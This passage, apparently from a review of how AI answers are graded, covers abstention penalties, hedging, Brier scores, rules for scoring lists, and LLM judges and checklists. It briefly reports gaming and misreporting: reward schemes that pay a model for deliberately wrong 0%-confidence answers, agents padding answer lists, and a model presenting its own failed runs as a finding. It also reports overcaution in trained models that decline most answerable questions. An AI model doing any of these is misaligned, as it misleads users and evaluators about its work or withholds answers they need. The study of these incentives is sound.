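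Multiple-choice exams have long used a milder version, which subtracts $1/(n-1)$ points for a wrong choice among $n$ options. With four options, the penalty is 1/3, so a blind guess gains nothing on average, and answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 25%. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried this rule on 31 models and reports that the strong GPT-5 models rarely abstained. That isn't a sign of overconfidence, because a test-taker who can rule out even one of four options should answer. The rule also ranked the models in nearly the same order as accuracy did.

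The same study tested confidence-based marking, in which the model adds a confidence level to its answer. Low confidence earns 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Medium confidence earns 2 or −2, and high confidence 3 or −6. Medium confidence has the highest expected score when the chance of being right is between 67% and 80%, and high confidence does above 80%. This rule never rewards a model for refusing to answer, because a low-confidence answer can't lose points.

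### What models do when they know the penalty

Kalai and colleagues added the scoring rule to every SimpleQA question and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still had negative scores, so answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

A model that abstains more often isn't necessarily following the stated threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed the abstention rate, which fell by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points,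 although a higher threshold should lead to more abstentions.

Moon also found that the models' decisions were inconsistent. On average, a model declined at one threshold but answered at a stricter one on 13.5% of questions, and one version did so on 40%. No single estimate of the model's chance of being right could justify both decisions. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt stated the probability that their answer was correct. The leading models did abstain more as the threshold rose, so these results may not apply to them. However, eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters behaved much like the small ones once they had the "I abstain" line.

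Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability, and released the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% to 4% as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.9. At 0.5, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" line. But when Moon did the conversion with one set of questions and applied it to another, the method did worse than that line at 0.75. A laboratory would therefore need questions with known answers that are similar to its own questions.

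In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) deleted the correct option from mathematics questions, so that abstaining was always right, and told models to abstain if no listed option was valid. Each model still chose a wrong option on some questions that it had answered correctly in every earlier run. GPT-5 did so on 10.2% of attempts at such questions, Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%, and GPT-4.1 nano on 45.5%. This behavior resembles that of the agents that chose PECAM1 by elimination after its data were gone.

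Halving or doubling the penalty made little difference, as one would expect if a model detects that no option is valid, since any penalty then makes abstaining best. Telling the models that there might be no valid option mattered much more. It cut Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate of wrong choices from 31.2%, when the prompt gave only the penalty, to 9.1%. Some of these errors therefore seem to come from assuming that a question must have an answer. The scoring also encouraged guessing, because with 4 points for a right answer and a penalty of 1, picking an option raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above 20%. A model that had not ruled out every option could therefore reasonably pick one.

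### Hedging as a signal of error

In the study by Sadi and colleagues, models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%). But a reader who checked only the hedged answers would miss the 75.3% of wrong answers that had no hedge.

Using wording to tell wrong answers from right ones gave an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance (AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in Zhang and Li's test of graders). In about two thirds of pairs of one wrong and one right answer, neither answer contains a hedge, so a reader can't tell from the wording which is wrong.

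Models also failed to mark answers as guesses when the question was visibly incomplete. Some questions didn't specify which chief or team they were about, so a model had to assume one to answer. Of the wrong answers to these questions, 27.3% contained a hedge, compared with 22.3% for complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of all answers to the incomplete questions stated the assumption or mentioned the missing detail.

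The study is limited by its prompt, which asked for concise answers and may have discouraged hedging, and by its use of little or no reasoning in all five models. The raters also disagreed a good deal at first about what counts as a hedge (a kappa of 0.50), but agreed completely after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again.

Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge carries some information, but a missing hedge is only weak evidence that an answer is right. A grader that follows SimpleQA's instructions ignores this difference. Two models that each get 50 of 100 questions right would receive the same accuracy, F-score and penalties even if one hedged only its 50 wrong answers and the other never hedged. Yet a user of the first model would know exactly which answers to check.

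The instruction is there because a model could avoid every penalty by adding "perhaps" if a hedge changed its grade from "incorrect" to "not attempted". A grader can prevent this without discarding the hedge by grading correctness first and recording the hedge in a separate column.

Turning a hedge into a number is hard because readers interpret the same words differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents the confidence in a statement as a range of probabilities that readers might take from it. A narrow range means readers would agree. It is simpler for a grader to ask the model for a probability.

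### Scoring stated probabilities

The usual measure is the Brier score. If a model gives its answer a probability $p$ of being right, and $o$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

and lower is better. "Pericytes, 80%" scores 0.04 if pericytes is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Suppose a model says 80% for ten answers and gets eight right. Its average is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16. If it had said 100% each time, it would have scored 0.20, and if it had said 50%, 0.25.

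Honesty is always the best policy under this score. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$.

The Brier score alone doesn't reward knowledge, because a model that gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score of 0. A grader can fix this by giving 1 point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier score. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right and the model states that confidence, its expected score is $q - q(1-q) = q^2$, so answers more likely to be right earn more on average. *Beyond Binary Rewards* similarly trains models on a combination of correctness and the Brier score, and reports gains in both accuracy and calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success.

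*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed combinations of correctness and calibration rewards lower accuracy, mostly on harder questions. This can happen, for example, when the Brier penalty has twice the weight of the reward for a correct answer. If a model has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% confidence, its expected score is 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0, so the model does better by not trying.

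Stated probabilities also have to vary to be useful, and often they hardly do. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a model's scores for its own answers took only 8 distinct values across 10,705 answers, and nearly all the scores were the same. If a model gives a probability of 90% for every answer, its Brier score depends only on how often it is right, and the probabilities can't help anyone choose between two of its answers.

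### Whether penalties reward timidity

One objection to penalties is that a developer could raise a model's score by training it to decline more often, and users would lose correct answers. Four leading models would have scored higher by never answering, which shows how strong that incentive can be. Moon saw the effect in a small model after training it to abstain according to stated thresholds. The trained model declined 94 to 95% of the questions that the original model had an estimated chance above 75% of answering correctly.

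Kalai and colleagues reply that each model should be tested at several stated penalties for wrong answers, including zero. A model that declines regardless of the penalty will score badly when wrong answers carry none. GPT-5-mini passed this check. It declined 63.2% of SimpleQA questions under the ordinary prompt but only 1.5% when the prompt told it to make its best guess. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, so abstaining had lost it some right answers.

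This reply doesn't cover ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because users rarely say how certain they want an answer to be. A data-analysis benchmark can also use withdrawals to detect a model that abstains too readily, because such a model will abstain on both the original file and the edited one. Zhang and Li's Claude agents passed that check.

The right penalty for a wrong answer also depends on how the answers will be used. A biologist choosing genes for a cheap follow-up experiment can tolerate many wrong suggestions, while a doctor checking a dose can't. If a benchmark publishes the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, readers can apply their own penalty. In the comparison above, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.16 points, roughly a sixth of the credit for a right answer.

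## Scoring answers that list several candidates

Answer B in the lung example, "Smooth muscle cells, pericytes or fibroblasts", names the right cell type and two wrong ones. Any-match grading, which accepts an answer if any part of it matches the key, would pass answer B. Longer lists pass more often under this rule because each extra name is another chance to match, so a model that listed every cell type in the lung would get full marks without opening the file.

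Some published graders can accept an answer that lists several candidates if one of them is correct. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to sound warmer and checked whether they then made more mistakes. They instructed their judge, GPT-4o, to mark an answer correct if "ANY part" of it agreed with the key, and incorrect only if it matched a wrong answer supplied with the question or directly contradicted the key. They designed this prompt for wordy replies, in which the answer may come after several friendly sentences, but it also allows lists to be marked correct. If the key is Canberra and the supplied wrong answer is Sydney, "Canberra or Melbourne" should pass, while "Canberra or Sydney" meets the conditions for both grades.

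Two of the researchers graded 235 answers by hand and agreed with the judge, GPT-4o, on 90.2% and 86.0% of them. They used the same criteria as GPT-4o, so the agreement shows that it applied the rule much as they did, not that the rule is sound. An unsound rule would distort their main comparison, between each model before and after training, only if the training changed how often models listed several candidates.

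Repeated attempts can have the same effect as a list. In *WideSearch* (2025), Wong, Wang and colleagues tested agents that fill in large tables from the web. OpenAI's o3 completed 4.5% of tasks on an average run and 9.0% in at least one of four runs. A user benefits from the extra runs only if they can tell which of the four tables is right. *OmicsBench* (2026), a set of long bioinformatics tasks, includes a standard message telling an agent to try again when its answer scores too low. If a benchmark gave full credit for success on a later attempt, an agent could submit its candidates one at a time.

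### One list under four rules

Suppose a model gives pericytes a probability of 0.4, smooth muscle cells 0.3 and fibroblasts 0.2, with 0.1 left for everything else. Only one cell type can be correct. The model can name its first choice, its first two or all three, and the table shows the credit it can expect:

| Rule | One name | Two names | Three names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any match earns 1 point | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
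| 1 point, divided by the length of the list | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| A wrong name cancels a right one | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A list of $k$ names that includes the right one has a precision of $1/k$ and a recall of 1, so its F1 is $2/(k+1)$. If a list of two names includes the right one with probability 0.7, and a list of three does with probability 0.9, the lists score 2/3 and 1/2 of a point with those respective probabilities.

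If the names already on the list have a total probability of $S_k$, adding another raises the expected F1 when

$$p_{k+1} > \frac{S_k}{k+1}$$

A second guess therefore raises the expected score whenever it is more than half as likely as the first. Here the third guess would need a probability above 0.23, but it has only 0.2. When the grader divides the credit by the number of guesses, adding a guess helps only if it is more likely than the average of those already listed, which can't happen if the model lists its most likely guesses first.

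F1 lowers the score for wrong names but still rewards guessing on questions with one right answer. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *DeepSearchQA*, a benchmark of 900 questions for agents that search the web. On a question with a single right answer, a response scores 1 or 0, and any extra candidate makes the score 0. For example, "Brazil and Italy" would score 0 as an answer to who won the 1994 World Cup.

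### Rules that require a commitment

The exam board AQA uses the fourth rule in GCSE science, which pupils in England usually take at 16. Its guide for teachers, *Marking and improving student outcomes in AO2-focused questions* (2019), states the principle as "right + wrong = wrong". The rule applies when a question asks for a set number of responses and a student gives more. Each wrong response cancels a right one, and a student gets nothing if the number of wrong responses equals or exceeds the number of marks available. AQA gives these examples:

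| Question | Student's answer | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Name two planets in the solar system (2 marks) | Neptune, Mars, Moon | 1 |
| | Neptune, Sun, Mars, Moon | 0 |
| What is the pH of an acidic solution? (1 mark) | green, 5 | 0 |
| | red, 5 | 1 |
| | red, 8 | 0 |

The colours come from universal indicator, a dye that turns red in strong acid and green in a neutral solution. "Green" contradicts the correct pH of 5, so it cancels the mark. "Red" isn't a pH, but it is consistent with an acid, so AQA treats it as a neutral remark that doesn't affect the mark. The last student gets zero because a solution with a pH of 8 is alkaline.

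Graders of language models need the exemption for neutral remarks too, because models often add context. According to answer E, pericytes express VELN2 most strongly, followed by smooth muscle cells. A grader that counted every cell type mentioned would find two candidates and give no credit, even though answer E clearly commits to pericytes.

AQA's rule is severe because, on a one-mark question, it gives "pericytes or smooth muscle cells" the same zero as "neurons", even though the first answer narrows the possibilities to two. This score is reasonable when a single calculation would have shown which candidate was right, as it would for VELN2.

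Haas and colleagues use a milder rule in SimpleQA Verified. A response may mention several candidates if it eventually commits to one, which the grader then marks. If it never commits, it counts as not attempted. They chose this rule so that models would gain nothing by listing guesses. In one of their examples, the answer that Barack Obama's children are "either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia" counts as not attempted. "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect, because it asserts that all three are his children.

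Under this rule, answer B counts as not attempted, while "pericytes or smooth muscle cells, most likely pericytes" counts as correct. If a benchmark subtracts points for wrong answers, an uncommitted list avoids the penalty, but so does "I don't know", so listing has no advantage over abstaining. The drawback is that the two replies score the same even when the list would be more useful to a reader.

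The answer format can also require the model to commit to one answer. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, has the model give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score on separate lines. The judge extracts one final answer, records "None" if there isn't one, and marks an ambiguous answer wrong. This format makes a grader less likely to mistake background for a second candidate. But a model can still cover several candidates with one broad term, such as "mural cells", so the answer key has to specify how precise the answer must be.

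### Questions whose true answer is a set

Some questions require a list as the answer. Suppose the user asks, "Which cell types in lung_cells.h5ad have a mean VELN2 expression above 1?" The answer is pericytes, at 2.41, and smooth muscle cells, at 1.37. A grader has to account for both missing and extra names.

BioASQ, an annual challenge in biomedical question answering, scores such questions by F1. BioASQ's *Evaluation Framework Specifications* define precision and recall for a submitted set $S$ and a key $G$:

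$$P = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|}, \qquad R = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}$$

F1 combines the two in the same way as F1@K, and a system's score is its average F1 over all the list questions.

BAISBench uses a different rule, which Zhang and Li describe. An answer earns full credit if it matches the key exactly and half credit if it contains some of the right options and no wrong ones. The two rules disagree about which mistake is worse:

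| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | BAISBench rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pericytes, smooth muscle cells | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Pericytes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Pericytes, smooth muscle cells, fibroblasts | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Pericytes, fibroblasts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Under F1, one name too many costs less than one too few. Under the BAISBench rule, the extra name costs everything.

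The scoring rule affects how sure a model should be before it adds a name. Suppose it is certain about pericytes and gives smooth muscle cells a probability $q$ of also belonging in the answer. Its expected F1 score is $1 - q/3$ if it lists only pericytes and $2/3 + q/3$ if it lists both, so it should add smooth muscle cells when $q$ is above 1/2. Under the BAISBench rule, the expected scores are $1 - q/2$ and $q$, respectively, which raises the threshold to 2/3.

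The BAISBench rule discourages padding but rewards leaving out uncertain candidates. If the key has five genes, a model that correctly names only the one it is surest of gets half credit, whereas F1 would give the same answer 0.33. A grader also has to exclude blank answers, because the empty set is a subset of every key.

Scoring a list also requires a rule for synonyms. PECAM1 and CD31 name the same molecule, but a simple string comparison might count one as right and the other as wrong. BioASQ counts an item once, no matter how many synonyms a system gives for it. Its experts also read the submitted names and add any missing synonyms to the answer key.

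The answer key can be incomplete. In *Overview of BioASQ Tasks 13b and Synergy13 in CLEF2025*, Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues (2025) explain that experts now start with enough relevant documents for each question, not all of them. After the systems submit their results, the experts add other relevant documents the systems found. Without such a step, a grader would penalize a system for finding a relevant document that the experts had missed. A key computed from a data file, like the one for VELN2, avoids this problem.

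### Lists that are too long or too short

Some developers deliberately make their lists longer. Nentidis and colleagues report that one team in the 2025 BioASQ challenge pooled all the answers from several models "to maximize recall", both for list questions and for questions with a single answer. In *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B*, Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter method that they used for list questions in the first round of the 2026 challenge, keeping only the items that at least half of their models had named. If three models answer "A and B", "A and C" and "A and D", the first method returns all four items and the second returns only A.

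Gupta and colleagues measured how often agents include too much. They put an answer in a separate category if it contained everything in the key plus at least one wrong item. The last column below is calculated from their figures and shows how often an answer that contained the whole key also contained something wrong:

| System | Exactly right | Whole key plus wrong items | F1 | Share of complete answers with wrong items |
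|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 10.3% | 81.9 | 13% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 8.1% | 79.0 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 59.4% | 6.6% | 73.2 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6% | 9.9% | 76.9 | 15% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 11.7% | 66.5 | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 1.9% | 22.2 | 13% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 listed the whole answer key plus wrong items least often (1.9%), but only because it seldom found the whole key. When it did, it added wrong items about as often as the Gemini agent. The ranking also depends on the score used. GPT-5 beats Gemini 3 Pro on exact answers but loses to it on F1.

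Gupta and colleagues call these extra items hedging, and describe agents that list many candidates to raise recall. They graded only the final lists, so their data can't establish that motive. An agent that includes Pluto among the planets may just be wrong about Pluto. In one of their examples, GPT-5 Pro found the right list of botanists but didn't remove those who had held a certain professorship, which looks more like a missed instruction than a hedge. The hedging category also misses some padded answers, because an answer that is missing any correct item counts as "partially correct" however many wrong ones it includes.

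Agents can also stop too early. Wong and colleagues found that recall was well below precision in every part of WideSearch, which means the agents omitted more correct items than they added wrong ones. A task counts as a success only if the whole table is right, with no missing or extra items. The best system succeeded on 5.1% of tasks, although its F1 for individual table cells was 57.3%. People working alone, with any tools they liked, succeeded on 20%.

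An all-or-nothing score depends heavily on the length of the answer. One task asks for every Taylor Swift concert over about 15 years, and the answer is a table of 533 rows and five columns, or 2,665 cells. An agent with an independent 99.9% chance of getting each cell right would complete the table without an error only 7% of the time. The all-or-nothing score suits users who can't tolerate a single mistake, but F1 better reflects how much of the work an agent did.

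A benchmark's questions should state its scoring rule, because the best number of candidates to list depends on that rule. *OmicsBench* partly does this by telling agents to include every correct choice and no unsupported ones.

### When a list is the right answer

Doctors usually can't identify the cause of a patient's chest pain straight away. They draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and order tests to distinguish between them. Giving only the most likely condition could leave out a rarer and more dangerous one. A scientist whose data fit two hypotheses equally well should likewise report both.

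In these cases, the evidence leaves several candidates open, and the list helps someone decide what to test next. Answer B's list isn't justified, because the file settles which cell type expresses VELN2 most strongly in human lungs. If the file came from three donors and the averages were 2.41 for pericytes and 2.40 for smooth muscle cells, the honest answer would name both. AQA's rule would penalize that answer, even though it would be better than naming only one.

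Ranking is one way to score such lists fairly. For questions with one right name, BioASQ accepts up to five candidates in order of decreasing confidence and reports three scores:

- Strict accuracy counts a question as correct only if the right name comes first.
- Lenient accuracy counts it as correct if the right name is anywhere on the list.
- Mean reciprocal rank, the official score, gives 1 point for a right name in first place, 1/2 in second, 1/3 in third and so on, and averages over the questions.

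If the three names on the list have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 of being correct, the list has an expected strict score of 0.4 and an expected lenient score of 0.9. Its expected reciprocal rank is 0.4 + 0.3/2 + 0.2/3, or about 0.62. Reversing the order lowers that to 0.48, so a model scores higher on this measure when it puts its most likely candidate first.

Lenient accuracy counts an answer as correct if any name in it matches, but every system is limited to five names, so none can raise its score by writing longer lists. The limit should match the number of candidates the user can follow up. A laboratory that can test only three genes needs to know the share of questions for which the right gene is among the first three.

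The measures can rank systems differently, as they did in the first batch of BioASQ's *Task 11b* in 2023. The system IISR-1 scored 0.42 on all three measures, as a system that gave only one name per question would. OWLMan scored 0.37 on strict accuracy, 0.58 on lenient accuracy and 0.46 on reciprocal rank. These figures fit a batch of 19 questions on which IISR-1 put the right name first eight times, while OWLMan put it first seven times and lower on its list four times. IISR-1 is better for a user who will read only the first name, and OWLMan is better for one who can check several.

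For questions with one right name, Ribeiro and colleagues merged their models' lists by giving each candidate $1/(60 + \text{rank})$ points from every list that included it. A name that two models put fifth gets 2/65, or 0.031, while a name that one model puts first gets 1/61, or 0.016. The merged order therefore depends much more on how many models named a candidate than on how highly they ranked it. For VELN2, an answer that several models recalled from the same textbooks could rank above the answer from the one model that had analysed the file.

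A ranking also can't show how far ahead the first candidate is, and a system loses nothing under BioASQ's three scores by filling all five places. Probabilities solve both problems if the grader uses a scoring rule that doesn't reward exaggeration, such as a version of the Brier score that covers all the candidates. If the score were just the probability given to the right candidate, a model that honestly reported 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 would average 0.29 points (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2²), but it would average 0.40 by claiming to be certain of pericytes. The model should also give a probability to "none of these", 0.1 in this case, so that the grader can score the list when every name on it is wrong.

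## How far automated judges and checklists can be trusted

Rules for penalties, hedges and lists only work if the grader can tell a right answer from a wrong one. For free-text answers the grader is usually a judge, and its accuracy depends heavily on what it gets to read. A benchmark can give the judge:

- only the question and the answer, so that it has to rely on its training and on how plausible the answer looks
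- the question, the answer and the material that the system retrieved, such as passages from papers
- the question, the answer and the answer key, so that it only has to compare the last two

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) compared all three on the solar cell questions from the first section.

### Three judges and 4,530 answers about solar cells

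The 755 questions concern perovskites, a family of crystals used in solar cells. The answer keys come from 45,441 records of devices described in published papers. Some questions ask for one value from one paper, while others ask for the highest reported efficiency, a count of papers, a median, a comparison of two materials or a trend over several years.

Qwen3-14B, a small open model, answered every question in six set-ups. It had no access to the papers in one, received passages selected by different search methods in four, and in the last received passages and could also query the device database in SQL. Only 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were right under fixed tolerances, such as 1% for a single value and 5% for a median.

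Three judges then marked each answer correct or incorrect without knowing which set-up had produced it:

| Judge | What it saw besides question and answer | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Reported accuracy (true value 20.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer key | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| | Nothing | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
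| Qwen3-14B | Answer key | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| | Nothing | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer key | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% |
| | Nothing | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

With the answer key, Opus made almost no mistakes. Without it, Opus agreed with the true verdict on 84.9% of answers, compared with 79.6% for a judge that rejected everything. The key mattered more than the choice of judge, since the smallest judge with the key had a higher kappa than Opus without it. But a key doesn't make a weak judge reliable, since Qwen3-14B accepted one in ten wrong answers even when it was given the correct value.

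When Opus graded 300 answers again without the key, it gave the same verdict on 97.3% of them, so running the same judge twice would not have exposed the problem.

### Why a few passages can't verify a median

The judge received at most eight passages, about 2,400 words in all, while many of the questions concern hundreds of papers. If each passage gave the efficiency of one device, and the eight devices were a random sample, a reader could be about 93% confident that the true median lies between the second-lowest and second-highest values. That range would usually be much wider than the 5% tolerance. The actual passages aren't a random sample, because a search engine picks those that most resemble the question.

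Without the key, Opus did no better than chance (kappa of 0.09 or less) on comparisons and trends, which depend on differences between such medians. With the key, its kappa was 0.90 for comparisons and 0.92 for trends.

Passages also helped less than expected with questions about a single paper. Opus accepted 35.0% of the wrong answers to these questions when it saw only the answer and 30.0% when it also saw the passages. A paper on solar cells typically reports its best device along with control devices and earlier versions. If an answer gives an efficiency of 16.5%, an excerpt may contain that number without showing which device it belongs to.

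Wrong answers from the database misled Opus most often. Without an answer key, it accepted 46.6% of them, compared with 6 to 11% of the wrong answers from the set-ups that used only passages. Showing Opus the SQL query and its results cut the database figure to 26.0%, and it then caught some faulty queries, including one that computed a mean instead of a median. With the answer key, it accepted 0.8%.

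A judge without an answer key also has to weigh evidence, and models do this unevenly. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models experimental results and asked how likely a related biological hypothesis was to be true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol tended to assign higher probabilities to true hypotheses than to false ones, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than those of a forecaster who always said 50%. The models were too doubtful overall and changed their estimates too much after each result. The study tested forecasting rather than grading, but a judge that reads passages also needs to weigh evidence well.

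### Errors that cancel out

With the retrieved material, Opus's grades gave an overall accuracy of 20.8%, very close to the true 20.4%, because its errors nearly cancelled. It misjudged about 628 answers, rejecting roughly 307 of the 924 right ones and accepting roughly 321 of the 3,606 wrong ones.

Let $a$ be the true share of right answers, $r$ the share of right answers that the judge rejects, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The judge then reports

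$$a(1 - r) + (1 - a)f$$

A judge that rejects 33.2% of correct answers and accepts 8.9% of incorrect ones reports roughly the true accuracy only when that accuracy is about 21%. With the same error rates, it would report 55% for a system that was right 80% of the time. A correct average on one set of answers is therefore poor evidence that a judge can grade a different set.

Judges' errors also change the ranking of systems. With the answer key, Opus ranked all six set-ups correctly. Without it, Kendall's tau fell to 0.73, or to 0.87 when Opus had the retrieved material. Without a key, both Qwen judges ranked the set-up with no access to papers first, although it was right only 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that set-up's wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%, so its measured accuracy would have been at least 65% and 87%, respectively.

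Han and colleagues did not isolate the cause. One plausible explanation is that a judge without an answer key compares the answer with what it learned in training. Qwen3-14B wrote these answers from memory, so the two Qwen judges had probably learned similar figures. If so, the judges were rewarding recall on questions about data.

The study covers one field and one answering model. The team also found 13 suspiciously high efficiencies in the records behind its answer keys, at least seven of them from papers on cells for indoor or dim light. Six keys relied on such values, but leaving out those questions changed kappa by at most 0.005.

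### Grading with a checklist

OpenBioRQ's open research questions have no answer key, so Jeong grades answers with checklists instead. For each question, a strong model writes five to eight criteria in advance, and every judge then uses the same list. There are four types of criterion:

- "Must mention" names a fact, mechanism or method that the answer should include.
- "Must acknowledge" names an uncertainty or gap that it should point out.
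- "Must ground" names a claim that it should back with real evidence, such as a paper, a trial or a tool result.
- "Must avoid" names a fault, such as inventing a citation or presenting an open question as settled.

Each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$ of 1, 2 or 3. The judge gives it a value $v_i$ of 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. For a "must avoid" criterion, 1 means that the answer avoided the fault. The score is

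$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

and 0.5 is a pass.

One question is whether treatments aimed at the glymphatic system, which clears waste from the brain along its blood vessels, could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. The criteria below come from the checklist for that question, and the three answers are invented. The first is a careful review of the literature, the second is a confident summary from memory with no citations, and the third is "I don't know".

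| Criterion | Weight | Careful review | Summary from memory | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions better sleep, or drugs that block the wakefulness signal orexin, as ways to increase clearance | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions the position of AQP4, a water channel, as a target | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Acknowledges that no therapy aimed at this system has entered Alzheimer's trials | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
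| Acknowledges that more clearance may not be enough to change the disease | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cites real preclinical evidence | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids claiming that such therapies are proven in people | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids inventing trial results or citations | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score out of 18** | | **16.5 (0.92)** | **10 (0.56)** | **5 (0.28)** |

The summary from memory passes without citing anything or acknowledging uncertainty, because the points for facts and for avoiding faults add up to more than half. A benchmark could prevent this by requiring every passing answer to meet the "must ground" criterion, whatever its total score.

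Averages over criteria can hide serious failures in other work too. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded models on tasks from their own research organisation, Epoch AI, using the criteria they would apply to an employee. The best models met 65% of the criteria on average, but their work on every task would have needed revision or been rejected. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including newer versions, met the employee standard.

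### Agreement between judges is not accuracy

Jeong first had judges score answers on a few general qualities, and the Spearman correlation between judges was 0.35. This measure compares how two judges rank the same answers, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With checklists fixed in advance, the correlation rose to 0.82.

Judges agree more when they use a checklist partly because they no longer have to decide what a good answer contains. This makes grading more repeatable, but a wrong checklist would raise agreement just as much. If a checklist for the VELN2 question required "smooth muscle cells", two judges could agree on every answer and mark down every correct one, much as Zhang and Li's judges did after a flip. No medical experts have yet checked OpenBioRQ's checklist grades.

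When a model writes a checklist, the criteria can also reflect what it learned in training, and another model trained on similar text will tend to give answers that match. The glymphatic checklist requires an answer to state that no therapy of this kind has entered Alzheimer's trials. If such a trial has begun since, an agent that finds and reports it could lose 3 points that an agent repeating the older view would get. OpenBioRQ's checklist writer also used model-written reference answers as background, and most of the citations in those answers did not support the claims they were attached to.

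Jeong's results without tools are consistent with this worry. On the 657 hardest questions, GLM-5.1 passed 26.6% with its ten search tools and 30.8% without any, while GPT-5.5 passed 66.7% with tools and 60.8% without. Even on the "must ground" criteria, where searching should help most, GLM-5.1 averaged 17.1% with tools and 19.3% without. The judge reads only the answer and the tool calls, so a citation recalled from memory can earn credit if it looks right. GLM-5.1's results may also be partly due to its often stopping using tools on hard questions. A high checklist score on these questions doesn't show that an agent looked anything up.

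### Scales, explanations and length

The numbers on a judge's scale affect its scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini grade the same answers on thirteen scales and converted every result to a range from 0 to 100. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average converted score was 97.4 on a scale from 0 to 5, 93.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 89.9 on a deliberately unusual scale from 0.74 to 1.48.

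Across six benchmarks, 14.2% of individual scores given on other scales differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0-to-5 scale. Differences this large were more common for open-ended tasks than for problems with a definite answer. Scores from benchmarks with different scales are therefore not comparable, even when converted to percentages.

Asking for a finer score or an explanation doesn't reliably help either. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. The ratings were usually more repeatable but not consistently more accurate. Judges that explained their verdict afterwards were the most accurate in five of eight settings, ahead of those that explained first or not at all. The study counted a verdict as accurate if it matched the majority vote of three stronger models,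 so these results also measure agreement.

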